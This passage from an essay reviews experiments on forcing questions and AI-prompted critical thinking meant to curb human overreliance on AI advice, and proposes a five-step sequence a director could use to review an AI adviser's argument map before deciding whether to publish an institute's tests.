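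The most likely explanation is that the model's outcome was coded backwards, with 1 meaning an inaccurate judgment. The table shows the model's estimates as published and with the coding reversed.

| Forcing question | Accuracy as published | Accuracy if the coding is backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| None | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

The reversed figures put the four groups in the same order as the raw data. They also fix a second contradiction. In the raw data, people were less accurate on the three plans with errors, but in the published model they were more accurate on them.

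If this is right, the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of a wrong judgment compared with no question. But the appendix gives two p-values for that comparison, 0.002 and 0.33. The second is corrected for multiple comparisons, but that correction should have raised 0.002 only to about 0.01. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the assumptions question is promising but unproven.

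The paper's claim that people found the what-if question more helpful is also doubtful, because ratings of the two questions didn't differ significantly. People rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, though the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried the different versions, six liked the assumptions question best and four preferred the what-if question.

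The interviews do suggest one benefit of both questions, which is that they often led people to read steps they had skipped and to go back to the source documents. Five of the 12 people interviewed had started with the finished text, and another three used the plan only as a reference. Reviewers who receive a map along with written advice might similarly ignore the map unless something makes them use it.

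### Questions about the reviewer's own reasoning

An AI adviser could also question the director's argument instead of defending its own. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) tested this with 402 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They had eight facts about each house, such as its living area and kitchen quality. They first made their own decision, selected the facts that supported it, and rated their confidence.

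The system then looked for weaknesses in that argument. To find a neglected fact X, it calculated how much X would change the model's confidence in the person's decision:

Δ = P(decision, given the chosen facts and X) − P(decision, given the chosen facts)

Suppose someone predicts a high price because of the living area and overall condition, and the model gives that prediction a probability of 0.55 based on those two facts. If adding the poor kitchen lowers the probability to 0.40, Δ is −0.15. The system asked about any change larger than 0.04, so here it would ask how considering the kitchen would change the person's confidence. It showed its own estimate and figures from past sales only after the person answered, and it never revealed its own price prediction. It used a similar method to find facts that didn't support the decision and arguments for a different price.

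Tian and colleagues compared questioning people about their reasoning with a standard design that showed the AI's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. People who were questioned agreed with 54 percent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 67 percent in the standard design. But they also disagreed with 28 percent of its right predictions, compared with 20 percent. The questions mostly made people less inclined to agree with the AI and hardly improved their ability to tell when it was right. By signal detection formulas, sensitivity rose only from about 0.39 to 0.47, while the criterion moved from −0.64 to −0.34.

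Even the fall in overreliance is hard to interpret, because the people who answered questions never saw the AI's predictions. When their answer matched a wrong prediction, they may have made the same mistake independently. Much of the benefit might come from hiding the prediction, which a designer could do without adding questions.

The questions didn't make people significantly more accurate than any other group, including people who worked without AI. They raised ratings of mental demand from 3.33 to 3.89 out of 5, and 75 of the 102 people who compared the two approaches would have preferred to get the AI's recommendation directly. Some said the questions gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves. Overreliance fell significantly only among people who knew something about real estate, were very familiar with AI, or had a university degree. This is mildly encouraging for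 expert reviewers, but the researchers compared many subgroups, so some differences will have arisen by chance.

The search for neglected facts worked because all eight facts were already in the data, so it wouldn't find facts missing from the data. An adviser could use the same method to point out that a director had ignored "the institute can fix the flaws in time". It could point out that developers may train on the tests only if somebody had put that possibility into the model.

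### Explanations framed as questions

A simpler approach is to phrase an explanation as a question instead of a statement. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which the AI's explanations took the form "If [reason], does it follow that [decision]?" People became better at detecting logically flawed claims.

A map could do this by turning its arrows into questions. When the director clicked on the arrow to the conclusion, the adviser would ask, "If publication will improve the method, does it follow that the institute should publish?" A director who tries to answer may well think of the missing premise about damage, whereas one who sees the same arrow as a statement could easily just agree. But the adviser would ask only about links it had drawn itself, so it would ask nothing about a consideration unrelated to any of them.

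Another option is to hide part of the map so that the director has to work out the rest. The evidence for this is weaker. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when an AI showed them a partial solution than when it gave no explanation, but they relied on them least when it showed the complete solution.

### A review sequence for a map

These findings and the earlier ones on omissions suggest a sequence of five steps. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The studies also don't report how long their questions took to answer, so the times in the table are guesses for a decision as important as publishing the institute's tests.

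| Step | What the director does | Evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Writes down a decision and a probability before seeing the advice | Mixed: forcing designs reduced overreliance with meals but not in psychiatry | 3 minutes |
| List considerations | Writes what matters to the decision and marks the critical items | Indirect, from clinical notes and legal disputes | 10 minutes |
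| See the map | Reads the map and checks it against the list | Maps reduced overreliance on verbal puzzles but not visual ones | 5 minutes |
| Attack one link | Picks an important and doubtful link, states what it assumes, and describes how it could fail | Mixed: the assumptions question did better than the what-if question, but neither clearly beat no question | 10 minutes |
| Decide | Records the decision, the new probability and the reason for any change | None | 2 minutes |

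Suppose the director first estimates a 50 percent chance that publishing is right. The list includes "the tests must still work next year", marked as critical. The map then appears, and none of its boxes covers this. The director next challenges the arrow from "publication will improve the method" to the conclusion. That step holds only if publication does no greater damage, so it would fail if developers trained their models on the tests. The director lowers the estimate to 35 percent and asks the adviser whether the institute could keep some of the questions secret.

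Writing a probability in the first step has an advantage over writing a verdict. Buçinca and colleagues mention research in which people resisted unsolicited advice that contradicted their first idea. A director who has written "don't publish" may feel obliged to defend it, whereas one who has written "50 percent" can easily move to 60. Everyone in the Graphionale experiment also judged first, so we don't know whether maps would have helped people who hadn't.

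For the fourth step, the adviser shouldn't supply a list of possible assumptions. A list could help if it happened to include the real problem, as in the experiment on plans, but those researchers knew where the errors were. An adviser that had overlooked a problem would probably leave it off the list too. The experiment with meals offers no guidance on this step because none of its three forcing designs required people to consider why the AI might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment as having done so.

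The last step is a rough check for illusory rigor. If the director's estimate rises from 50 to 75 percent, the director should be able to name a reason on the map that was new or that the map made clearer. If there isn't one, the tidy layout may have caused the rise, and the director should consider going back to 50.

### When the sequence is worth its cost

The sequence takes half an hour per decision. If publishing wrongly would lose the institute 500 eight-hour working days, or 4,000 hours, the sequence is worth the time as long as it prevents that mistake in at least one in 8,000 such decisions. For 20 routine decisions a week, though, it would take ten hours, and a tired director would soon fill in the answers without thinking.

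The larger drawback may be that people reject good advice. In the experiment on house prices, the questions cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 13 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by about 8. The AI was right on eight houses in ten. Over 1,000 decisions, people would accept about 25 fewer wrong answers and reject about 63 more right ones. The questions would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the AI were right 98 percent of the time and people reacted in the same way, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about 30 times as much harm.

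Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving forcing functions for the small share of cases where they are most likely to improve the decision, using the AI's uncertainty as one guide. Relying on uncertainty would miss the cases where the adviser is confident but wrong. The institute could instead choose by the stakes and use the full sequence for any decision it can't undo. For routine advice, the director could use only the first step and look more closely when the adviser disagrees.
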